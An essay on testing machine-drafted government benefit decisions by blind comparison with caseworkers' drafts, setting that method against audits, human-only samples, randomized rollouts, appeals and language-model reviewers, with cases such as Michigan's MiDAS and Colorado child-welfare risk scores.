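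A successful blinding check does not stay valid for long either. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) found that language features reveal machine text well, but many of them depend on the model and the type of text. A check on refusal letters from one model is therefore weak evidence about that model's questions to claimants or the refusal letters from the vendor's next model. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of people who use language models to answer surveys, cites research suggesting that human writing may be starting to resemble machine output. If caseworkers pick up the phrases of the tools they use, their unaided drafts will be harder to tell from the software's.

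### How correct guesses distort the result

Partial recognition can change the outcome of a test even if most reviewers don't know who wrote what. Suppose a reviewer compares 100 pairs in which the caseworker's and the machine's drafts are equally good. In 50 pairs, she has no opinion about who wrote which draft and is equally likely to choose either. In the other 50, she believes she has identified the machine draft, and she is right in 40 and wrong in ten. She chooses the draft she attributes to the machine only 30 percent of the time. On average, she would choose the machine's draft in 44 of the 100 pairs, instead of the 50 expected if she never guessed the author.

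| Reviewer's guess | Pairs | Machine wins if guesses don't matter | Machine wins with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 20 | 12 |
| Wrong | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| None | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 44 |

The machine gains two wins where the reviewer mistakes the caseworker's draft for the machine's, but loses eight where she is right. Its share drops from 50 to 44 percent, and it would fail a test that required 45. The general rule is

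distortion = (right guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all pairs × penalty.

Here the penalty is 20 percentage points (50 minus 30). Multiplying it by the blinding index of 0.30 gives a distortion of 6 points. At an index of 0.2, the conventional limit for good blinding, the machine would still lose 4 points. If reviewers deferred to machines, as the Greek teachers did, the distortion would be the same size but in the software's favor.

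The formula works only if the quality of a draft does not influence the guess. Suppose reviewers have no prejudice, but many machine drafts cite the wrong provision. Reviewers recognize those drafts by the mistake and rightly reject them. The table could then contain the same figures, with 12 wins in the 40 pairs where the reviewer guessed right, and the share of 44 percent would be a fair result. Comparing the pairs guessed right with the pairs guessed wrong therefore cannot distinguish this agency from the one with prejudiced reviewers.

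An agency can run a separate experiment to measure how much reviewers penalize a draft they believe software wrote. It gives reviewers two caseworkers' drafts of the same closed case and labels one of them, chosen at random, as written by software. If the label has no effect, reviewers should prefer that draft half the time. If they prefer it only 30 percent of the time, the penalty is 20 percentage points, and the agency can use this figure to estimate how far recognition may have distorted its main test. The penalty in a blind review is probably smaller, because reviewers who guess from style are less certain than reviewers who see a label. The experiment misleads staff, so the agency should run it after the main test and explain it to them afterwards.

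It could be larger because of the ["Replicant Effect"](#), which *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes as a loss of trust in machine writing that appears when readers believe a collection mixes human and machine texts.

A blind review needs a mix of human and machine drafts, so reviewers can suspect that software wrote any given draft, including a caseworker's. That suspicion might not arise in an office where everyone knows that software writes everything.

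### Looking for a machine's mistakes without knowing the author

Under blind review, an official cannot single out machine drafts to check for typical faults such as invented citations. Gosciak and colleagues mention several high-profile cases in which language models fabricated information in policy and legal research. A citation in a machine draft looks the same as one from a colleague of 20 years whose references the reviewer no longer checks.

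The better reviewers use their knowledge of a draft's source, the more protection blinding takes away. The caseworkers in Los Angeles knew that a chatbot was advising them, and they still accepted many wrong answers. But the researchers had asked them not to consult outside tools, so they had to judge the suggestions from memory. An official with the statute at hand could do better if knowing the source prompts her to check it.

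Checking every draft, whoever wrote it, for citations of repealed or irrelevant provisions restores most of the protection of blind review. In a test with 200 pairs of drafts, if looking up the citations in a draft takes five minutes, checking only the machine drafts would take about 17 hours and checking all 400 drafts about 33. The agency would also learn from the extra checks how often its caseworkers make these errors, which would give it a benchmark for the software.

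If a clerk marks a citation as invented before the reviewer sees the draft, the reviewer will almost certainly guess that software wrote it. If the clerk corrects the citation without telling her, she judges a better draft than the software produced. In a periodic test, the clerk should therefore check the draft separately and add the findings after the reviewer has submitted her verdict. In a live case, the check has to come before the signature because an applicant's benefits depend on the decision, and the agency should log each fault so that corrections don't hide the software's errors.

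Looking up a citation shows that the provision exists, was in force on the relevant date and contains the words quoted in the draft, but not that it supports the conclusion. A model may cite a real rule on quitting for health reasons in a case about unpaid wages, and only someone who reads both the rule and the file will notice. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that chatbots should quote the policy word for word so that caseworkers can verify an answer themselves. An agency can require such quotations from both caseworkers and software, which makes the check quicker without revealing the author.

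The list of faults to check should include typical human ones, such as a missed deadline or a paragraph left over from another claimant's letter, and the agency should update it when the software changes. The agency can't anticipate every fault. If a vendor reports that its software used last year's earnings limits for three days, whoever keeps the list of authors must be able to find the affected drafts immediately and stop them before an official signs, even though this ends the blinding for those cases.

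## Blind review compared with other forms of oversight and audit

A blind comparison needs two drafts and a reviewer who can check them against the file. Some of the worst failures of government software involved no draft to compare, and others came from faults nobody could have found by reading a draft. An agency has at least seven other ways to check its decisions. An official can openly approve each draft, quality assurance staff can re-examine a sample, and people can keep deciding some cases without software as a benchmark. The agency can also introduce a tool at random, compare outcomes between groups of applicants, learn from appeals, or have another language model review the drafts.

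### Michigan's accusations of fraud

In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a $47 million system from private vendors, to search claims for signs of fraud. By 2015, the state had accused about 40,000 people of fraud and seized millions of dollars from wages and tax refunds. According to Ho and colleagues, a later analysis found that 93 percent of the system's fraud findings were wrong, and most had taken effect without human review. If that rate held for all 40,000, about 37,000 accusations were false. The number is often given as over 20,000, perhaps because the analysis covered only some of the cases.

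Comparing these findings with decisions that caseworkers had drafted independently would have exposed the problem, because the two would have disagreed in almost every case. But a simpler check would have been enough. An investigator who re-examined 20 randomly chosen flagged claims would almost certainly have found at least 15 of the accusations unfounded.

Blinding could still have helped her. An investigator who knows that software has flagged a claim may mistake an ordinary discrepancy for a sign of fraud. The agency could have mixed the 20 flagged files with 20 unflagged ones and told her only afterwards which were which. This hides the flag instead of the author, since a flag contains no prose that could reveal its author.

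California had similar trouble with a system that Pondera, a Thomson Reuters company, built for it in December 2020. The state stopped payment on 1.1 million claims that the system flagged as potentially fraudulent, and 600,000 of them turned out to be legitimate. A flag that is wrong more than half the time may still be a useful reason to review a claim, but it is a bad reason to stop someone's benefits before that review.

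### Approving every draft or re-examining a sample

Open approval is easy to introduce, because an official has to sign the decision anyway, and it can stop a mistake before it harms anyone. How well it works depends partly on how common mistakes are. If officials in Michigan had read the files behind the accusations, even careless ones would have noticed that most were unfounded. But when the software is wrong in only two cases out of 100, an official can easily stop checking its drafts. Open approval also gives the agency no estimate of how many errors got through.

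Routine quality assurance provides an estimate of quality, and its reviewers can fail a draft that would have won a blind comparison. But little happens when states do badly in federal reviews of unemployment decisions. From 2010 to 2019, states met the federal standard only 52 percent of the time, and New Jersey, Florida and Pennsylvania met it less than 5 percent of the time. A state that falls short has to submit a corrective action plan, which may be only a few sentences long. The only harsher penalty is cutting off the state's administrative funding, which the federal government appears never to have done. A blind test would also change little unless the agency had decided beforehand what it would do about a bad result.

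A general sample also contains few examples of any rare kind of decision. If fraud findings were 2 percent of a state's determinations, a quarterly sample of 100 would include about two. Michigan could have passed such a review while sending out thousands of false fraud accusations. An agency that introduces software for one kind of decision therefore has to sample those decisions separately.

What reviewers measure matters too. Quality control for food assistance in the United States focuses on incorrect payment amounts. The federal government also tracks improper denials but does not penalize states whose rate stays high. Improper denials, including those with procedural faults, rose from 34 percent of all denials in 2019 to 45 percent in 2023.

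*Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes Insight, the Social Security Administration's software for checking draft disability decisions. Insight can check every draft, and it alerts staff to about 30 kinds of possible error. For example, it compares a rule about the claimant's age with the date of birth in the agency's records. Staff who prepare decisions after hearings can run it before a decision goes out, and appeals staff run it on decisions under review. The software does not choose an outcome or recommend a remedy.

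A blind reviewer with the file could also notice that a draft applied the wrong age rule, but only in the cases she was given. Insight can search all cases, whether a person or a machine wrote the draft. The agency's internal studies associated Insight with better and faster work, but Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy have been limited. In a survey, most staff who had volunteered to try Insight considered its feedback accurate, but the Colorado trial showed that user satisfaction is weak evidence of a tool's effects.

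The same agency also found errors that a blind comparison would probably have missed. Its appeals office recorded why it and the federal courts sent cases back, and used color-coded tables to show which errors were common where. It then did focused reviews of individual judges' decisions. Nearly all the errors were inadvertent. Judges had apparently adopted shortcuts that skipped a required step but usually led to an acceptable result. A reviewer who takes the same shortcut will not notice that the step is missing from either of two drafts. The agency found these shared errors because people outside the hearing offices had rejected the decisions.

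### Keeping some cases for people

An agency that lets software draft nearly all its decisions soon has no decisions made without the software to compare them with. In 2020, the American law professors David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho proposed addressing this with "prospective benchmarking", in which the agency has officials decide a random sample of new cases without the tool, then compares the results with those from cases decided with it.

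Reserving some claims for caseworkers to decide without the software detects drift. If they grant 55 percent of 1,000 reserved claims and the agency grants 62 percent of the rest, the gap is too large to be due to chance. Without the reserved claims, the agency might attribute a rise in its grant rate to a change in the economy. But the gap does not show which decisions are right. The software may be too generous, or the caseworkers may be repeating an old mistake that the software avoids.

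The arrangement requires the agency to keep enough staff who can still draft decisions. It can also be unfair to the claimants in the sample if people are slower or less accurate than the software. The benchmark may also deteriorate, because caseworkers who draft one decision a week will lose practice, and their unaided work will then make the software look better than it is. Rotating all caseworkers through the reserved cases for weeks at a time would help maintain their skills.

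A human-only sample and a blind review work well together. The software can also draft the cases reserved for caseworkers, at almost no extra cost, and the agency can seal those drafts until the caseworkers' decisions are final. Reviewers then compare the two drafts blind. Because the caseworkers wrote theirs under ordinary pressure, without knowing which cases would enter the test, the comparison isn't distorted by special care and doesn't rely on an outdated backlog.

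### Risk scores in child welfare

Unlike blind review, randomized introduction tests whether a tool changes what officials do. The agency introduces the tool in randomly chosen offices, teams or weeks, so any difference between decisions made with and without access to it is probably due to the tool or to chance. The method therefore suits risk scores, which blind review handles badly.

Douglas County, Colorado, used a score from 1 to 20 to help child welfare teams decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The score predicted whether authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The county randomly chose which teams could see it. Eiermann and colleagues studied transcripts of 41 meetings, in which teams discussed 207 reports. They found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In one, a team that had planned to close a report of physical abuse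 saw a score of 16 and reconsidered. Overall, the scores were not significantly associated with the teams' decisions.

Teams in Douglas County had instructions to discuss a report and reach an assessment before looking at the algorithm's score. Green mentions this kind of arrangement as a promising way to keep people from relying too heavily on an algorithm. But it may have made the teams too ready to dismiss the score. They explained away scores that differed from their own assessments, for instance by saying that the software gave too much weight to a family's history. This was sometimes reasonable, because the score did not take the current report into account.

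Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a similar score in a large county in the western United States, where for technical reasons teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. The working paper covers about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. When the score was available, teams investigated fewer low-risk reports and more often chose a less intrusive procedure for those they did investigate. The effects were small and faded over time, and the score made no difference to how teams handled higher-risk reports. Vaithianathan works at the research center in Auckland that helped develop the Douglas County tool, but the findings seem too modest to be promotional.

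By contrast, Eiermann and colleagues report that in a larger trial in Douglas County, access to the score made teams slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports. An agency therefore can't assume that a score will affect its staff as it affected another county's. It also can't rely on a trial of a few weeks, because an early effect may fade.

Blind review of drafts would have revealed none of this. A reviewer could compare two scores for the same child, say a 9 from a caseworker and a 16 from the software, without knowing which was which, but neither would come with reasons she could examine. The outcome of a single case would not show which score was right either. At the time of the study, a child with the highest score had a 35 percent chance of being removed from home within two years, so most children with that score would stay at home even if the score was accurate. Scores have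 to be tested on many cases, by checking whether children with higher scores are removed more often. Even an accurate score only predicts removal, which is not the legal test for opening an investigation.

An agency can compare recommendations that officials write after seeing a score with recommendations written without it, as the Colorado trial compared assisted and unaided questions. In Douglas County, the reviewers would presumably have found no difference. That finding would have been correct, but the county could not have learned from it that staff were ignoring the tool, and had to observe the meetings to find out.

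A similar problem arose in 1989, when the US Internal Revenue Service tested an "expert system" that guided telephone staff through the questions to ask a taxpayer. Preliminary results suggested a 21 percent improvement in accuracy. Government auditors then pointed out that nobody had checked whether staff used the system properly, or at all, and the White House budget office refused further funding until there was more testing. Even with random assignment, an agency has to log who opens a tool and what they do with its output.

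The equivalent of blinding for a predictive score is to withhold it from the decision-maker, so that it cannot influence the decision. Social Security used a model to estimate which pending claims were likely to succeed and moved those forward in the queue, but did not show the estimates to the people deciding the claims. The model greatly overpredicted awards, identifying 10 percent of cases as likely awards when the average rate was 2.5 to 3 percent. Because the decision-makers did not see the estimates, this error could affect only how soon a claim was heard.

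### Outcomes by group and appeals

Statistical audits can reveal harm across a whole caseload without anyone rereading a file. The agency compares grants, refusals or investigations between groups, ideally before and after it introduces the software. Once it has reliable data on group membership, the analysis takes little work. Haim and Vaithianathan cite research on one state where child welfare scores led to more investigations of poorer families in some counties but reduced disparities in others, a difference that a statewide average could have hidden.

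In a randomized trial by Grimon and Mills, a child welfare tool reduced both racial disparities and the number of injuries that hospitals recorded. Hospital records are valuable because they do not depend on the agency's judgment. A blind reviewer can say whether a recommendation is well reasoned, but not whether the child was later hurt. A statistical audit, however, rarely explains a gap between groups, and it will miss errors that affect all groups equally, as MiDAS's false accusations could have done.

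Appeals can correct an individual decision and bring in evidence that was missing from the file when the drafts were written, such as a letter the agency lost. Comparing drafts based on the same incomplete file cannot supply that evidence. But appeals depend on people having the time and knowledge to contest a decision. Green points out that the burden falls on them after the harm has occurred, and Ho and colleagues think individual appeals probably do little for accuracy across the system.

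In Michigan, litigation brought compensation but took nearly ten years. More than 8,000 people shared a $20 million settlement, an average of at most $2,500 each. In a separate federal case, the court refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a class because their circumstances differed too much, and only four plaintiffs remained. That case depended largely on the wording and timing of the notices they had received. The courts had little occasion to consider how the agency could have built or supervised a better system.

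Delay can make an appeal worthless. Most Social Security disability claimants who appealed between 2008 and 2019 waited more than a year for a resolution, and nearly 110,000 died before receiving a final decision. Blind review before a decision is signed could prevent some of these appeals if the official notices that one draft overlooks evidence and chooses the other.

Appeals are more useful to the whole agency if someone records the reason for each successful appeal, as Social Security's appeals office did. Agencies should still be careful about treating the reversal rate as an error rate, because the people deciding appeals differ in strictness, and claimants with weak cases or no help may never appeal.

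### Language models as reviewers

Another language model can review drafts at a small fraction of the cost of a human expert. It could compare human and machine drafts, score each against a rubric or look for specified faults. The evidence suggests that it is much better suited to some of these tasks than others.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, GPT-4o marked answers to the Polish appeal board exam more leniently than the examiners did. An agency that used such a model to check drafts against a minimum standard could approve many that its own experts would fail.

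Automated judges can also be biased toward machine text. In *LitReview Arena*, the automated judge favored machine text where experts had ranked human drafts first. In a paired comparison, this bias is more serious than leniency, because adding ten points to every draft leaves the ranking unchanged, while a preference for machine writing can change which draft wins. Concealing the author would not solve this, because the preference can arise from the text itself.

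Some models do better, as Nagl and colleagues found with German law exams. But a model can closely match human graders' ranking and still give marks that are too high throughout. An agency needs to check both the ranking and the pass rate on drafts that its own staff have graded, and repeat the check when either the drafting model or the reviewing model changes. Otherwise, both models may make the same legal error, and the reviewing model will approve the drafts that most need further review.

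A language model is more useful for deciding which drafts people should read. Imagine that 150 of 10,000 drafts contain a serious error, and a model flags 500 drafts, including 90 of the 150. Staff who read those 500 could find up to 90 errors, compared with about seven or eight if they read 500 drafts chosen at random. The other 9,500 drafts would contain the remaining 60 errors, and the agency cannot estimate how many the model misses unless staff also read a random sample of the drafts it didn't flag.

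| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind review of drafts | Differences in quality, with less influence from attitudes to machines | Shared errors, bare scores, facts outside the file | Human drafts and expert reviewers |
| Open approval | Visible faults in a live case | Faults a trusting official overlooks, the overall error rate | An official's time on every case |
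| Quality assurance sampling | How often decisions break set rules | Rare errors, faults the rules do not cover | Trained scorers |
| Human-only sample | Differences between decisions made with and without the tool | Which decisions are right, old human errors | Staff who keep deciding cases unaided |
| Randomized introduction | A tool's effect on decisions, time and appeals | Whether the changed decisions are correct | Delay for some offices, careful records |
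| Outcomes by group | Gaps across the whole caseload | The cause of a gap, errors that affect all groups | Reliable group data and analysts |
| Appeals | Errors that people contest, including missing evidence | Errors that nobody contests | Hearings and long waits |
| Another language model | Specified faults in large numbers of drafts | Errors it shares with the drafting model, faults in text it happens to favor | Running costs and regular checks by people |

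### What to combine and when to draft twice

Blind review is most useful to an agency that also uses methods that can find what it misses. A sensible first step would be to introduce the tool in randomly chosen offices, because once every office has it, no offices are left for comparison. The agency would also follow cases through to the decision and any appeal, and record how staff use the tool. This would show whether the tool saves time and changes outcomes, which reviewers can't see in a draft.

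After machine drafting is introduced, the cases reserved for human drafting provide material for a blind test every few months. Quality assurance staff should also score the drafts in each test against a panel's agreed answers to catch errors that human and machine drafts share. The agency can then use outcome statistics and the recorded reasons for successful appeals to choose which cases to test next. If refusals of one group suddenly rise, or judges keep sending back decisions for the same reason, the next test can include more cases of that kind. Simple automated checks can run on every draft, but an official still has to read each one before signing it.

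This arrangement avoids the most expensive part of the Copenhagen proposal, which is producing two drafts in live cases. An agency that makes 100,000 determinations a year and double drafts 10 percent of them needs 10,000 human drafts. At an hour each, that is the work of about six full-time caseworkers. A periodic test with 200 pairs needs only 200 hours of drafting, or no drafting beyond ordinary work if it uses the reserved cases.

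Most of the extra comparisons add little information about average quality. If verdicts are independent and there are no ties, the margin of error for the preference share is about seven percentage points with 200 pairs and one point with 10,000. Few decisions about a tool depend on that difference. If the same small team judges all the pairs, the gain in precision is even smaller.

The reason to use double drafting in live cases is therefore to prevent errors, and how many it prevents depends on the type of claim. In undisputed layoffs, perhaps one machine draft in 100 reaches the wrong outcome. If caseworkers always get such claims right, drafting all 100 again finds that one error and takes 100 hours. An official who spends 20 minutes checking each machine draft against the file needs about 33 hours for the same 100. Even if officials catch only 70 percent of errors this way, checking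 takes about 48 hours per error found. Double drafting takes about twice as long, not counting the time to read the second draft.

For disputed claims, the machine draft might be wrong in 20 cases out of 100. Drafting again would then take about five hours of staff time per error, and a wrongful refusal can cost a claimant months of income. A second draft may be worth the time, especially if the agency knows that officials have trouble spotting the errors when they see only one draft. It helps less if caseworkers make the same mistakes as the software. Before committing staff to double drafting, an agency can use its periodic test to estimate how often the machine draft is wrong and how often caseworkers make the same mistakes.

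### Evaluation as part of due process

Ho and colleagues argue that agencies in the United States have a legal duty to carry out tests of this general kind. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court held that courts deciding which procedures the Constitution requires must weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk that the government will wrongly take it away and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. An agency that has never measured its software's errors doesn't know that risk, so nobody can weigh these factors properly.

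A hearing protects one claimant, but a small change to a program can affect thousands. Ho and colleagues therefore draw on the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who argued in the 1970s that due process should include managing the quality of decisions across the system. They conclude that adopting AI in benefits programs without evaluating it is probably unconstitutional.

The courts have not gone this far. According to Ho and colleagues, a Michigan court found that the unemployment agency's use of untested automated decisions violated the state constitution. But a federal appeals court gave the agency's supervisors immunity because they had not violated clearly established law. Courts also hesitate to order agencies to do particular studies.

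Ho and colleagues take seriously the objection that a duty to test only new software would favor bad existing systems. Missouri's food assistance program, for example, had not automated its decisions, but it had so few staff that applicants could wait hours on the telephone for a compulsory interview. The state then refused people for not completing the interview, and a court found that this violated due process. Ho and colleagues propose matching the amount of testing to the risk, letting agencies begin with small pilots, and allowing those without figures on human performance to collect them while they try the software.

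The Missouri case also shows a limit of blind review. Two drafts of such a refusal would both correctly state that the applicant had not completed an interview, but the file would not show the hours the applicant had spent on hold. Test calls could have revealed the problem. In 2021, researchers made 2,000 calls to government offices and found that fewer than 40 percent of those to unemployment agencies reached a person. The Internal Revenue Service has long tested whether callers can get through and whether they receive correct answers.

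Knowing how often reviewers prefer human or machine drafts is not enough for the weighing in *Mathews*. A blind test comes much closer to what Ho and colleagues want if reviewers also check both sets of drafts against agreed answers and count the wrongful refusals. The agency can then say whether people or software pose the greater risk to claimants. It would still have to measure delay and whether recipients understand the decision, both of which Ho and colleagues include in a proper evaluation.

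### Green's objection to human oversight

Green argues that people fail to catch errors when they oversee tools, and that requiring human oversight also makes flawed tools look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, when sentencing. The court was worried about the score's accuracy, so it required a list of warnings and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score has no purpose if it is not allowed to affect any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, warning the judge does not make it accurate.

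Oversight can also shift blame. Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The vendors and the police chief blamed poor investigation, although the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The investigators should have done better, but they had not chosen the technology. Green thinks agencies and vendors too often take credit for an algorithm's successes and blame its failures on the staff who operate it.

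This criticism also applies to blind review before the signature. An agency could announce that its officials choose the better draft without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote it, which sounds more rigorous than ordinary approval. If a bad decision got through, the agency could blame the official who chose the draft. Blinding makes the choice depend less on feelings about machines, but it does not give the official more time, better evidence or the authority to stop using the software.

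The objection is somewhat weaker for written drafts than for scores. Green argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. A reader of a draft can at least compare a quotation with the letter it comes from or look up the statute, though she may still miss what the draft leaves out.

A periodic blind test can provide the evidence that Green wants from an agency before it adopts a tool. He proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages. First, the agency must justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision and show that the planned human oversight works. Then the public must be able to examine this justification, and the agency may not use the algorithm without democratic approval. A blind comparison can show how good the drafts are, and planted errors can show how many faults officials catch in the agency's planned open review.

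Neither result can settle whether software should draft refusals of disability benefits at all, since people may reasonably object even if the drafts are good. A blind test can also give false reassurance if the managers who bought the tool choose the cases, set the threshold and decide whether to publish. An outside body should therefore approve the design and receive the results, including bad ones. Before the test begins, the agency should name the senior manager who has to withdraw the tool if it fails.
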